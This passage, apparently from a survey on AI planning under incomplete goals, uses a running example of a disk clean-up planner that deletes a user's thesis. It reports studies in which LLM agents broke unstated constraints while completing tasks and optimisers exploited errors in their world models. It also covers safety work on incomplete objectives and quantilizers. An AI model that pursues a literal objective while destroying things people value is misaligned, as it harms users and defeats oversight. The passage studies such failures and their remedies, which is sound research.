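Deleting the thesis therefore adds a penalty of 1, and deleting the log and the cache adds a penalty of 2. For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the state after it reaches the original goal. It then tries to reach each listed agent's goal from that state, restoring the saved copy between attempts. If it gives up on a goal, it adds a penalty equal to the weight of that agent-goal pair. For policy side effects, the planner checks whether the agent's own plan would still work, either from the start or from some later step.

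Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, prove that the translation is correct. Every plan for the new problem contains a plan for the original problem whose side-effect score is no higher than the new plan's cost. Conversely, every plan for the original problem extends to a plan for the new problem whose cost is no higher than the original plan's score. The lowest cost in the new problem therefore equals the lowest side-effect score in the original.

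They tested the methods on twelve problems, including the truck problem and adapted versions of standard problems about planes, floor-painting robots and hoists. Ordinary planning made at least one listed goal unreachable in five of the twelve. Minimising goal side effects prevented this in every problem except the truck problem, where unreachable goals fell from 3 to 1. Minimising changed facts removed the goal side effects in four problems, but in the truck problem it only lowered changed facts from 17 to 13 and still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In one floor-painting problem, it cut changed facts from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

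These methods were slower than ordinary planning, which took about half a second per problem. Minimising goal side effects took 14 to 97 seconds, not counting the translation. Adding irrelevant objects to one hoist problem increased the time to minimise changed facts from 7 seconds to 164.

Klassen and colleagues caution that the number of side effects depends heavily on the details of each problem. The goal-based method also considers only what other agents might do immediately after the plan, not while it runs or much later. It protects only the listed goals, so deleting the thesis gets a perfect score of 0 if nobody lists submitting it as a goal.

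### Side effects on what people know

A plan can leave every goal reachable and still cause trouble by changing what people believe. If a planner copies the thesis to tape and deletes it from the disk, the owner can still submit it. But if nobody tells her about the copy, she may think the thesis is gone and start rewriting it. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith call unintended changes to knowledge or beliefs epistemic side effects. Their longer paper, *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), extends a method from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to avoid some of these effects, but only in certain cases.

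Klassen, Muise and McIlraith's *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* presents a planning method that lets a modeller state preferences about beliefs and converts them into action costs. The paper mentions a household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards, so that a person no longer knows where things are. If the modeller preferred that the person have correct beliefs about the cupboards, the planner would favour a plan that includes telling the person about the change. In the disk example, a similar preference would lead the planner to favour adding a message to the owner.

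In one experiment, eight agents each had a secret and could move around and make announcements. The planner found a four-action plan when it considered only the goal. When it also tried to give the agents as many true beliefs as possible, it took about twice as long and found a 19-action plan that satisfied 63 of the 128 listed preferences. No plan could satisfy more than 64, because the list paired each fact with its opposite and no agent can believe both.

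However, giving people more true beliefs is not always better. Someone who changes a bank password may not want anyone else to know the new one. A planner that maximised everyone's knowledge would keep the password secret only if someone had thought to add a preference for secrecy.

### Why learned models may make goals less complete

When one person writes both the action model and the goal, the model usually covers little beyond the task and the person knows what is in it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that goals may become less complete when a program learns the model from data. They describe six situations:

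- The person does not realise that a side effect is possible. Describing the robot's surroundings by hand might have reminded them of the vase in its path.
- They misunderstand what a term in the model refers to, such as how small an object has to be to count as "small".
- They do not know that the model has a term for something they care about, so they leave it out of the goal.
- The model has no term for the side effect, so the goal cannot mention it directly.
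- The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible, so the person sees no need to rule it out.
- They expect the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

The thesis could disappear for several of these reasons. For instance, a learned model might represent the thesis as "file 17", and the person writing the goal might not know which file that is.

Learned models could also help. A general-purpose model might include many facts that a person would never have written down for one task, and a planner could detect changes in them. This would work only if the learning program recorded effects irrelevant to the task. Klassen and colleagues make this argument without measuring how often learned models lead to incomplete goals. They note that standard planning benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because the benchmarks assume that every goal is complete.

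### Asking the user

A planner can also ask a person which side effects are acceptable. Klassen and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that asks users which features of a situation are safe to change. In the disk example, the planner could ask whether it may delete the thesis, learn that it may not, and then ask about the log and the cache. Even on a disk with 30 files, it could ask only about the files in the plan it was considering.

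The planner can also offer several different plans and let the user choose one, as Nguyen and others proposed in 2012 for cases where the planner does not know the user's preferences. The user can then catch side effects that the model does not include. An administrator who sees "delete the log" in one of the plans may remember that a program has the log open. The drawback is that someone has to read and compare the plans.

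The methods need different things from people, and each can fail to protect the thesis:

| Method | What it needs | How it could lose the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| List prohibitions | Someone who foresees the harm, and terms in the model to describe it | Nobody thinks to protect the thesis |
| Minimise changed facts | A model that includes the facts people care about | Deleting the thesis removes one file, and the safer plan removes two |
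| Preserve other people's goals | A list of their likely goals and actions, and much more computing time | The list omits submitting the thesis |
| Ask what may change | A model that includes the relevant facts, and a user who knows the answers | The administrator does not know what "file 17" is and agrees to delete it |
| Offer a choice of plans | Several different plans, and a user with time to compare them | The administrator picks the shortest plan without checking the file |

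The last two failures can happen because the person answering may not be the person who loses the file. Asking the file's owner would probably prevent them, but the planner needs information about who the owner is.

### Language models and unstated requirements

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want, so they might be able to infer what a goal leaves out. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this on five standard planning domains. They removed one to five conditions from each goal and asked language models to recover them. They also gave the models the plan that a simulated user expected, which offered clues about the missing conditions. But the user had false beliefs about the starting situation, so some of the expected actions were misleading.

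None of the language models asked questions unless the prompt told them to. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, identified the complete goal in 52% of the planetary rover problems but only 12% of the satellite problems. Gemma-4-26B identified it in 4% of the satellite problems.

In a second experiment, the language models asked questions, and another language model answered them as the user. This sometimes helped a lot. Gemma's success rate in a block-stacking domain rose from 13% to 42% with one prompt and from 11% to 47% with another. But Qwen's best result, on the rovers, fell from 52% to 37% with the same prompt wording. The language models also added false conditions to the goal more often after asking questions. With that wording, the share of Qwen's answers containing a false condition rose from 11% to 36%.

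The simulated user often listed the missing conditions outright, so some of the improvement came from being told them rather than working them out. It also sometimes gave false information. Real users might be more accurate, but they are unlikely to state their goals in the planner's notation.

False conditions can cause problems too. If a language model correctly added a condition to keep the thesis but wrongly added another to keep the log, the planner could delete only the cache. That would leave 92 units in use, and the task would have no solution.

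Many language-model agents now use software tools to carry out tasks. Unlike sound planners, they choose actions as they go, with no proof that those actions will reach the goal, even in a model of the world. But they too have to work with incomplete instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each model was combined with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. Each agent received complete instructions in some runs and, in others, instructions whose goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. With three attempts in every condition, the study comprised 20,160 runs.

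| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed all constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually failed to complete the task when the goal was missing, so a user would notice that something was wrong. Without the constraints, they completed it as often as before but broke a constraint in every completed run. A user who checked only the finished work could easily miss the violation.

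The 4.7% does not measure disobedience, because the agents were not told to follow the missing constraints. The tasks also included tools that gave access to protected information or allowed forbidden actions, so the figure may overstate how often agents would break an unstated rule in ordinary work. The 98.7% suggests that listing prohibitions works well for these agents.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much it would help if someone answered the agents' questions. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked for clarification with that agent's average result when given complete instructions. When the instructions left out the goal, the share of runs that succeeded on both counts rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the instructions left out the constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked about constraints.

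### Boston's school start times

An incomplete objective caused trouble in Boston in 2017, when the city's public schools used an algorithm to choose new start times. School districts often spread start times across the morning so that one bus can serve several schools. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* that choosing the times involves estimating transport costs and balancing them against other objectives. This is optimisation rather than planning, because the output is a timetable instead of a sequence of actions, but the result also depends on what people include in the objective.

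Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, then doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already helped Boston take 50 buses off the road with a routing algorithm. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, their tool for school start times looked for schedules that could not improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. The criteria came from community feedback. Best Practice AI's brief secondary account lists them as the number of buses, the number of students starting after 8 a.m. and parents' satisfaction.

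The schedule did well on one of its main aims. K-12 Dive reports that roughly three-quarters of the district's high-school students would have started at a time better suited to their age. In December 2017, the Boston School Committee approved the first changes to start times in 30 years, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019). Parents, community groups and city councillors objected strongly. Two weeks after the vote, the district announced it was shelving the plan.

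The main complaint was disruption. Best Practice AI says that almost 85% of the district would have had new start times and that many Black and brown families would have been worse off, although the district had hoped to reduce inequality. The criteria apparently failed to capture how much change families could accept, even though the designers had chosen them using community feedback. Parents might well have supported later starts for teenagers, then found that their younger child's school would start an hour earlier.

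People were able to stop the plan because a timetable is easy to inspect. A family did not need to understand the algorithm to see that its school's new time would not work. The district could also calculate the effects of a policy in advance. Eger, a district official, told Route Fifty that seeing the cost and equity effects had been "really eye opening". But those calculations did not show officials how families would react.

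Delarue later told UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, where he now teaches, that optimisation was important, but that it was more important for people who knew the school district to be able to explore the options themselves. He and his colleagues applied this in San Francisco, which asked in December 2020 for help with its school start times. They used a simpler estimate of transport costs and looked for schedules that were "good enough" instead of the best. Producing a schedule took tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. The researchers write that the experts' objectives were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized". Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet, look at the resulting schedules and try again, which let them discover requirements they had not thought to state at the start.

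San Francisco adopted three start times and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. A year later, a majority of the elementary-school parents and staff surveyed approved of the changes. But a state law required later start times, and the schools were teaching online during the planning, so the interactive tools may not be the only reason for these results.

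## Why search tends to choose plans where the model is wrong

A rare error in an action model can affect nearly every plan a planner returns. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans. The model describes 990 of them correctly, and each of those takes 10 steps. The other ten rely on an action whose description lacks a precondition. They have only 7 steps because they omit the ones that would make the precondition true, and they fail when someone carries them out. Choosing a plan at random would fail 1% of the time, but an optimal planner, which here returns the shortest plan, would fail every time because all ten faulty plans are shorter than any plan that works.

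Searching less would reduce the risk. If the planner picked ten plans at random and returned the one that scored best, it would fail about 10% of the time. With 100 plans, it would fail about 65% of the time.

The direction of the error matters. If the ten faulty plans had appeared to cost 13, an optimal planner would never have chosen them and nobody would have noticed the mistake. A missing precondition can only make plans look better than they are, because removing a precondition from an action's description cannot invalidate a plan but can add new ones for the planner to choose from. The same is true of removing a condition from the goal, which is how "delete the thesis" became a valid plan for the disk. A missing effect can make an action look better or worse than it is. Omitting the rebuilding of the cache makes deleting the cache look too useful, but omitting some of the space an action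 frees makes that action look less useful than it is.

### The optimizer's curse

A similar effect occurs with numerical estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no estimate is biased.

Let option i have true value μᵢ and estimated value Vᵢ, and suppose each estimate is right on average. Call the option with the highest estimate w and the one that is really best b. Then V_w ≥ V_b, because w has the highest estimate, and μ_w ≤ μ_b, because b is the best option. Subtracting gives

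V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side is the estimation error for b. Which option is really best does not depend on the estimates, so this error is zero on average. The average error for w is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever estimation errors can change which option ranks first.

The table shows the average error for w if all the options are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

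| Number of options | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

A planner that minimises cost underestimates the cost of its chosen plan by the same amount. The effect grows slowly with the number of options, but planners can compare many plans. With a million independent estimates, it would be about 4.9.

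Correlation between the errors weakens the effect because an error that all the options share does not change their ranking. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average error for w is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. Plans that use the same actions share errors about those actions, so a thousand similar plans behave more like a much smaller number of independent ones. A shared error can still make the chosen plan fail, but comparing more plans doesn't make that error larger.

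The effect is also weaker when the options differ a lot in true value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average error for w falls from 0.85 to 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from a correction Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, so the effect fades more slowly than they first reported.

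If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best guess, even if the result is disappointing. The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose there are twenty equally good options, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for ten options and 3 for the other ten. The highest estimate will belong to one of the less reliable ten more than 95% of the time. So if an action model is less accurate about unusual actions than routine ones, an optimal planner will tend to choose plans with unusual actions.

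Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior expectations before choosing. If true values have a known average and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, an estimate 3 above the average should count as 1.5 above. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, it should count as only 0.3 above. This correction removes the expected disappointment if the assumptions about the spread of values and errors are right. It wouldn't save the thesis, because the estimate that deleting it takes one action is already correct.

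The curse also affects policy research. When researchers fit a model to data, use it to choose a policy and then use the same model to estimate the policy's benefit, the estimate tends to be too optimistic. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines this problem in the matching of refugees to places.

### When the objective omits something people value

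An objective that omits something people care about is wrong in the same way every time, so its errors don't cancel out across all the options as random errors do. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

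*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that this is not obviously true if the variables in the objective only have to reach plausible values. "Bring disk use below 90" is such an objective, and the planner can achieve it without doing anything extreme by deleting the log and the cache. "Make disk use as low as possible" would require the planner to delete every file it can.

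*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In its model, the world has L attributes that people value, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

One example in the paper is a system that recommends content. People value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of the four values, and limited resources keep the sum of the squared values at or below 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0, so utility starts at 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximizes it by raising both to about 7.1 and cutting the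 other two to 0. This raises the objective from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

According to their first theorem, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

The second theorem says how bad the result can be. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising an incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to u or below, under these conditions:

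- Utility, the objective and resource use are all continuous and increase with each attribute they depend on.
- For every u, the states that respect the resource limit and have utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either exceeds the limit or makes people worse off than u.
- The robot keeps going until the objective approaches its highest possible value.
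- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The argument for the theorem starts with the set of all feasible states with utility of at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest value of the objective. If an omitted attribute has room to fall in that state, the robot can lower it slightly and raise an attribute in the objective. The new state is feasible and has a higher objective value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising the objective therefore has to leave the set.

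The second condition often holds when attributes have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last. Neth raises two objections to the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, omitted attributes may not be able to fall very far. If the recommender's four attributes had started at 2 instead of 5, optimising revenue and engagement would have raised utility from 8 to 14.1. Second, the condition rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, but incomplete objectives can clearly cause harm under such functions too.

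Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, optimising the objective eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It would hold for a planner told to free as much disk space as possible, since the owner would rather have a full disk than lose the thesis. Neth's result, like the original theorems, describes the long run and does not specify how soon people become worse off.

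### Planners that use learned models

Many recent planners use a world model, a program that learns from data to predict what actions will do. World models make errors in many places. Researchers call it model exploitation when optimisation finds behaviour that works in the model but fails in reality.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how this develops during a search. They used the cross-entropy method, a standard planner for world models. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after each repetition.

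In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The planner's current plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 repetitions, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, even though the predicted results kept improving. At some point during the normal search, the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed in 64 of those 122.

The researchers traced these failures to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The world model learned both rates and underestimated the change in position from each action by half. The search then favoured actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%.

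Among problems that the planner had already solved, the model's predicted cost was almost useless for telling plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. The predicted final states of the failing plans also looked realistic. This is expected, because the search had selected plans whose predictions looked like success.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found a more specific error in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. When the arm missed the cube, the world model still predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. Better search could not fix this, so the researchers collected the planner's failed attempts, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one kind of world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

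Some planners are affected more than others. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved earlier in the search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a planner that uses gradients, which might be expected to find a model's errors more easily, with planners that rely on sampling. All overestimated their results by similar amounts, and the paper found no evidence that adding the gradient-based method led to more exploitation of the model's errors.

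Theory also gives a reason to expect some exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions and a rich enough set of policies, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or all the policies are equally good, either in the model or in reality. The theorem shows only that a misranked pair exists. A planner might never choose the worse policy, and the difference between the two might be tiny.

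Larger mistakes can be ruled out if the planner doesn't look too far ahead. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model never misjudges the probability of any outcome of an action by more than δ. The paper proves that the model cannot reverse two policies by more than ε, measured both in the model and in reality, if the planner's effective horizon is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

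With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. If the model were a hundred times more accurate, H would rise only to 101 steps.

### Remedies and their limits

**Accepting the first adequate plan.** If a planner tried the 1,000 plans in random order and accepted the first one costing 10 or less, it would fail only 1% of the time. With a limit of 8, it would always fail, so the limit must be one that sound plans can meet. The planner also gives up any savings from a better plan. In the wall experiment, stopping the search early succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 39% for the full search.

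This does not help much if many of the adequate plans are harmful. If the disk planner chose deletions at random until use was below 90, it would delete the thesis first a third of the time. Otherwise, it would delete the log or the cache first and have an even chance of deleting the thesis next, so the thesis would survive only one time in three.

Neth suggests stopping the optimisation when people notice things getting worse, even if they can't measure exactly what they value. That could work for a public policy with gradual effects, but it would be too late for a deleted file.

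A planner can penalise plans whose predicted results are unreliable. If each of the ten faulty plans had a penalty of more than 3, an optimal planner would choose a working plan. One common method is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree. Tian and colleagues tried this with five models, and success on the wall task rose from 39% to 61%. But models trained on the same faulty data may all make the same mistake.

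Their own method worked better. They trained a small network to estimate the total of the five actions between two successive states. During planning, they applied the network to the states that the world model predicted and penalised any plan whose actions didn't match the network's estimates. This raised success on the wall task to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where they measured it. Success didn't improve significantly in the six combinations that rarely lost working plans, and in one of them it fell from 67% to 52%.

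Neither kind of penalty would protect the thesis. The model is certain about what deleting it will do, and its prediction is correct.

**Planning for the worst case.** In robust planning, the modeller specifies a set of possible models, and the planner chooses the plan whose worst result across them is best. If the set includes a model with the missing precondition, the ten faulty plans fail under that model, so the planner avoids them. But it may also reject plans that would almost always work. In the disk example, planning for the worst case leads to deleting the thesis, as maximising robustness does.

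One could try to allow for every possible omission, including things the objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best worst-case strategy in their model is then to switch the robot off immediately, because it might otherwise make a tiny improvement to something in the objective while doing enormous damage to something outside it.

To get a more useful result, they assume that the robot wastes no resources and that a person keeps updating the objective. At each update, the objective covers the attributes where a given amount of resources currently adds most to utility. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates, people are guaranteed to benefit until those attributes no longer matter more than the rest. Neth objects that a related version of this method requires the person to know how much every attribute matters, and people often use incomplete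 objectives because they can't measure everything they value.

**Sampling among good plans.** Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a safer alternative to maximising. It starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that people normally use. It then ranks the plans by estimated value and samples from the best fraction q of that distribution. If the base distribution is uniform over the 1,000 plans, the results are as follows:

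| q | Plans it samples from | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the chance of failure is at most 1/q times as high. A smaller q gives plans with better estimated values but a weaker guarantee. If administrators delete irreplaceable documents once in a thousand clean-ups, a quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in a hundred, which may still be too often if it runs every day.

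The guarantee depends on having a safe base distribution. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one author called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Some planners for world models apply the idea more loosely by keeping the search close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions near those that a robot's existing policy would choose, and reports that this reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) matches the planner's first samples to the training data and proves a limit on the model's error for those samples, but the limit no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining them.

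*CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to judge proposed plans, and makes only short corrections to them. Choosing the best of a few proposals is less prone to the optimizer's curse than searching through thousands of action sequences, but it is still affected.

Familiar behaviour can also omit what the model omits. If administrators have often deleted logs without checking whether a program had them open, a planner that imitates them will skip the check too.

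## Explaining a plan by comparing it with an alternative

None of the remedies for faulty search reliably protects the thesis, so someone still has to judge each plan before carrying it out. An explanation can help if it gives that person a reason they can check. The simplest reason for including an action is what it makes possible later in the plan.

### Explanations built from causal links

A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and that a later action, or the goal, needs it. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, use these links to build proofs. They write CR(s, p, s′) to mean that step s makes fact p true for step s′. Two rules then give reasons for a step:

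- If s makes part of the goal true, s is necessary.
- If s makes a fact true for s′, and s′ is necessary, then s is necessary.

Two more rules cover planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. Every task in the original request is necessary, and so is every step that comes from breaking down a necessary task.

In their example, someone wants to send a picture from a phone, and the plan includes opening the photo album. The program proves that this step is necessary:

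1. Sending the picture is necessary because it was part of the request.
2. Pressing "send by e-mail" is necessary because it is part of sending the picture.
3. Selecting a picture is necessary because "send by e-mail" works only on a selected picture.
4. Opening the album is necessary because the user can select a picture only in album mode.

Similar rules explain why one step comes before another. For example, a step that would make a fact false may have to come after a step that needs that fact to be true.

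Seegebarth and colleagues tested the method on a plan with 26 actions, which the planner had built by breaking down 21 larger tasks. They gave the program two seconds for each of these 47 steps. It found between 1 and 8,147 proofs per step, and 961 on average. An action near the start of a plan can support several later ones, each of which supports others, so the number of proofs can grow exponentially with the distance to the goal. The hard part is therefore choosing a proof that suits the listener. Leaving out proof steps the listener can fill in shortens the explanation but makes the proof incomplete.

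The paper describes these explanations as provably correct with respect to the planner and concludes that a user "can always feel certain" about them. That is too strong if the user takes an explanation as a claim about the world, because the causal links come from the model. If we extend the method to numbers, it can prove that deleting the log is necessary because the plan needs the 4 units this frees. It would give the same proof even if another program had the log open and the deletion freed nothing.

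"Necessary" also has a narrow meaning here. It means that this plan would fail without the step. Seegebarth and colleagues point out that a different plan might not need it. "Delete the thesis" is necessary in this sense because removing it from the one-action plan leaves disk use at 95. An owner told only that deleting her thesis was necessary might not realise that deleting the log and the cache would also work. To find that out, she has to ask about an alternative.

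### What people ask about plans

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that a planning system should be able to answer. The disk provides an example of each.

| Question | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why do that? | Why delete the log? | It frees 4 of the units the plan needs |
| Why not do something else? | Why not delete the log and the cache? | That takes two actions, and deleting the thesis takes one |
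| Why is this plan better by some measure? | Why is deleting the thesis cheaper? | Each deletion costs one action |
| Why is something impossible? | Why can't disk use fall below 80? | Deleting all three files leaves exactly 80 |
| Why replan now? | Why replan after deleting the log? | Disk use is still 95, and the plan relied on 91 |
| Why not replan now? | Why keep the plan when a download has added 1 unit? | Deleting the log and the cache still brings use down to 89 |

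"Why do that?" can mean different things. In a long plan, the person asking may not see which later step the action supports. For example, Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for peak demand in the evening. In a short plan, the purpose is usually clear, so the person more likely means "I would have done something else", and "Because it got me closer to the goal" would be a useless answer.

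The alternative the person has in mind is called the foil. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that people don't always state it in full. The question "Why doesn't the plan delete the log?" leaves the rest of the alternative open, so every plan that deletes the log is a foil. If someone just asks "why this plan?", the foils are all the other plans.

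Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, studied what people ask in practice. They showed 15 people with no background in planning three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and planes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. Six of these were about things like the animation software. The researchers classified the other 151, or 89.9% of the total, as contrastive questions about the plan:

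| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this action here rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why isn't this action in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does this action happen at this time? | 14 |
| Why do these actions happen in this order? | 10 |

The 89.9% depends on a broad definition of "contrastive". The researchers treated "why is this action in the plan?" as a comparison with leaving the action out, so almost any question about an action would count. Only 35 of the 168 questions, or 21%, contrasted an action with a specific replacement. The instructions for two of the videos also told participants to ask about the plan's decisions. For the other video, participants could ask anything, but 65 of their 67 questions began with "why".

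### Computing the alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer such a question by adding a constraint to the planner's model and running the planner again. If Π is the original model and φ is the constraint, they write the restricted model as Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. On the disk, the method works as follows:

1. **Question:** The owner asks why the plan deletes the thesis rather than leaving it alone.
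2. **Constraint:** The program turns this into the requirement that the plan must not include "delete the thesis".
3. **Restricted model:** The program adds a new fact, "the thesis deletion has not happened", which is true at the start. It adds this fact to the goal and makes "delete the thesis" remove it. No action can make the fact true again, so a plan that deletes the thesis can no longer reach the goal.
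4. **New plan:** An ordinary planner solves the restricted model and returns a plan that deletes the log and the cache.
5. **Comparison:** The program shows the two plans together. The original takes one action and the new one takes two.

To require an action instead of forbidding it, the program adds a fact that only this action makes true and makes that fact part of the goal.

The comparison shows the owner that the only advantage of deleting her thesis is saving one action. An optimal planner would have chosen the other plan if the model had assigned a cost of more than one action to losing the thesis, so the comparison alone shows that this cost is at most one action. The original plan's total cost is 1, all of it from carrying out the deletion, so the model assigns no cost to losing the thesis. The owner can now choose the second plan or add keeping the thesis to the goal.

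The wording of the question affects which plan the owner sees. Suppose she asks, "Why delete the thesis rather than the log?" For a replacement like this, Krarup and colleagues run the plan up to the questioned action, substitute the person's action and plan again from the resulting state. Deleting the log leaves 91 units in use, so at least one more deletion must follow. Deleting the cache and deleting the thesis each take one action, so the planner might return "delete the log, then the thesis", which destroys the thesis anyway. To be sure of seeing the plan she had in mind, the owner would have to add that the thesis must stay.

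The method allows such follow-up questions. A person can add constraints one at a time, return to an earlier plan or try a different constraint, and stop when they are satisfied or decide that more questions will not help.

Fox and colleagues had suggested a similar procedure and noticed that the planner might undo the person's action. If the disk had a recycle bin, the planner could restore the log and then delete the thesis. Forbidding the planner to return to the earlier state may not be enough, because it can sometimes rejoin its original plan by a longer route. In that case, they suggest that the explanation should compare the costs of the two routes.

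Krarup and colleagues give the example of a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. The original plan takes about 20 units of time. One question is why Tom drives to another shelf after finishing his work, since the trip looks pointless. When a constraint forbids the trip, the plan takes 23.5 units because Tom blocks Jerry's way. The comparison shows why the trip is useful.

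Another question is why Tom doesn't prepare a particular shelf. The planner returned a 23-unit plan in which he prepares the shelf but nobody uses it. The researchers then required the action to contribute to the goal, and the planner returned a 29-unit plan in which Tom puts a pallet on the shelf and picks it up again. Both alternatives are worse than the original plan, but neither shows whether the shelf has a sensible use.

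### Why the comparison misses the open log

The planner computes the alternative in the same model as the original plan. If a program has the log open, deleting the log and the cache leaves 92 units in use, but the comparison would still present these deletions as a valid way to save the thesis, and the owner would probably be glad to accept them.

More questions would produce more plans from the same faulty model. A person who keeps asking until a plan looks good is also searching, so an error that makes plans look better than they are can mislead that person as it misleads a planner.

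A person who spots the error can sometimes work around it. Krarup and colleagues note that a constraint can stop the planner from using an action when some condition is false, which is almost the same as adding a precondition. But the person and the planner must share a vocabulary, and the disk model has no term for an open file. An administrator who knows that the log is open could only forbid deleting it. If the thesis must stay too, no valid plan remains to compare with the original.

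Explanations about replanning can have the same problem. Fox and colleagues describe a system that lists the fixed facts a plan's actions require and notifies the planner if one changes. Like a plan validator, it cannot catch a missing precondition.

### How well comparisons work

Adding constraints usually does not make planning much slower. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 restricted problems from standard planning competitions. Their planner failed to solve 86 of them in the time allowed, but the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for each problem they tested. In another experiment, they added up to twelve constraints to each of 30 problems, and the planner still solved 20 of them within five minutes.

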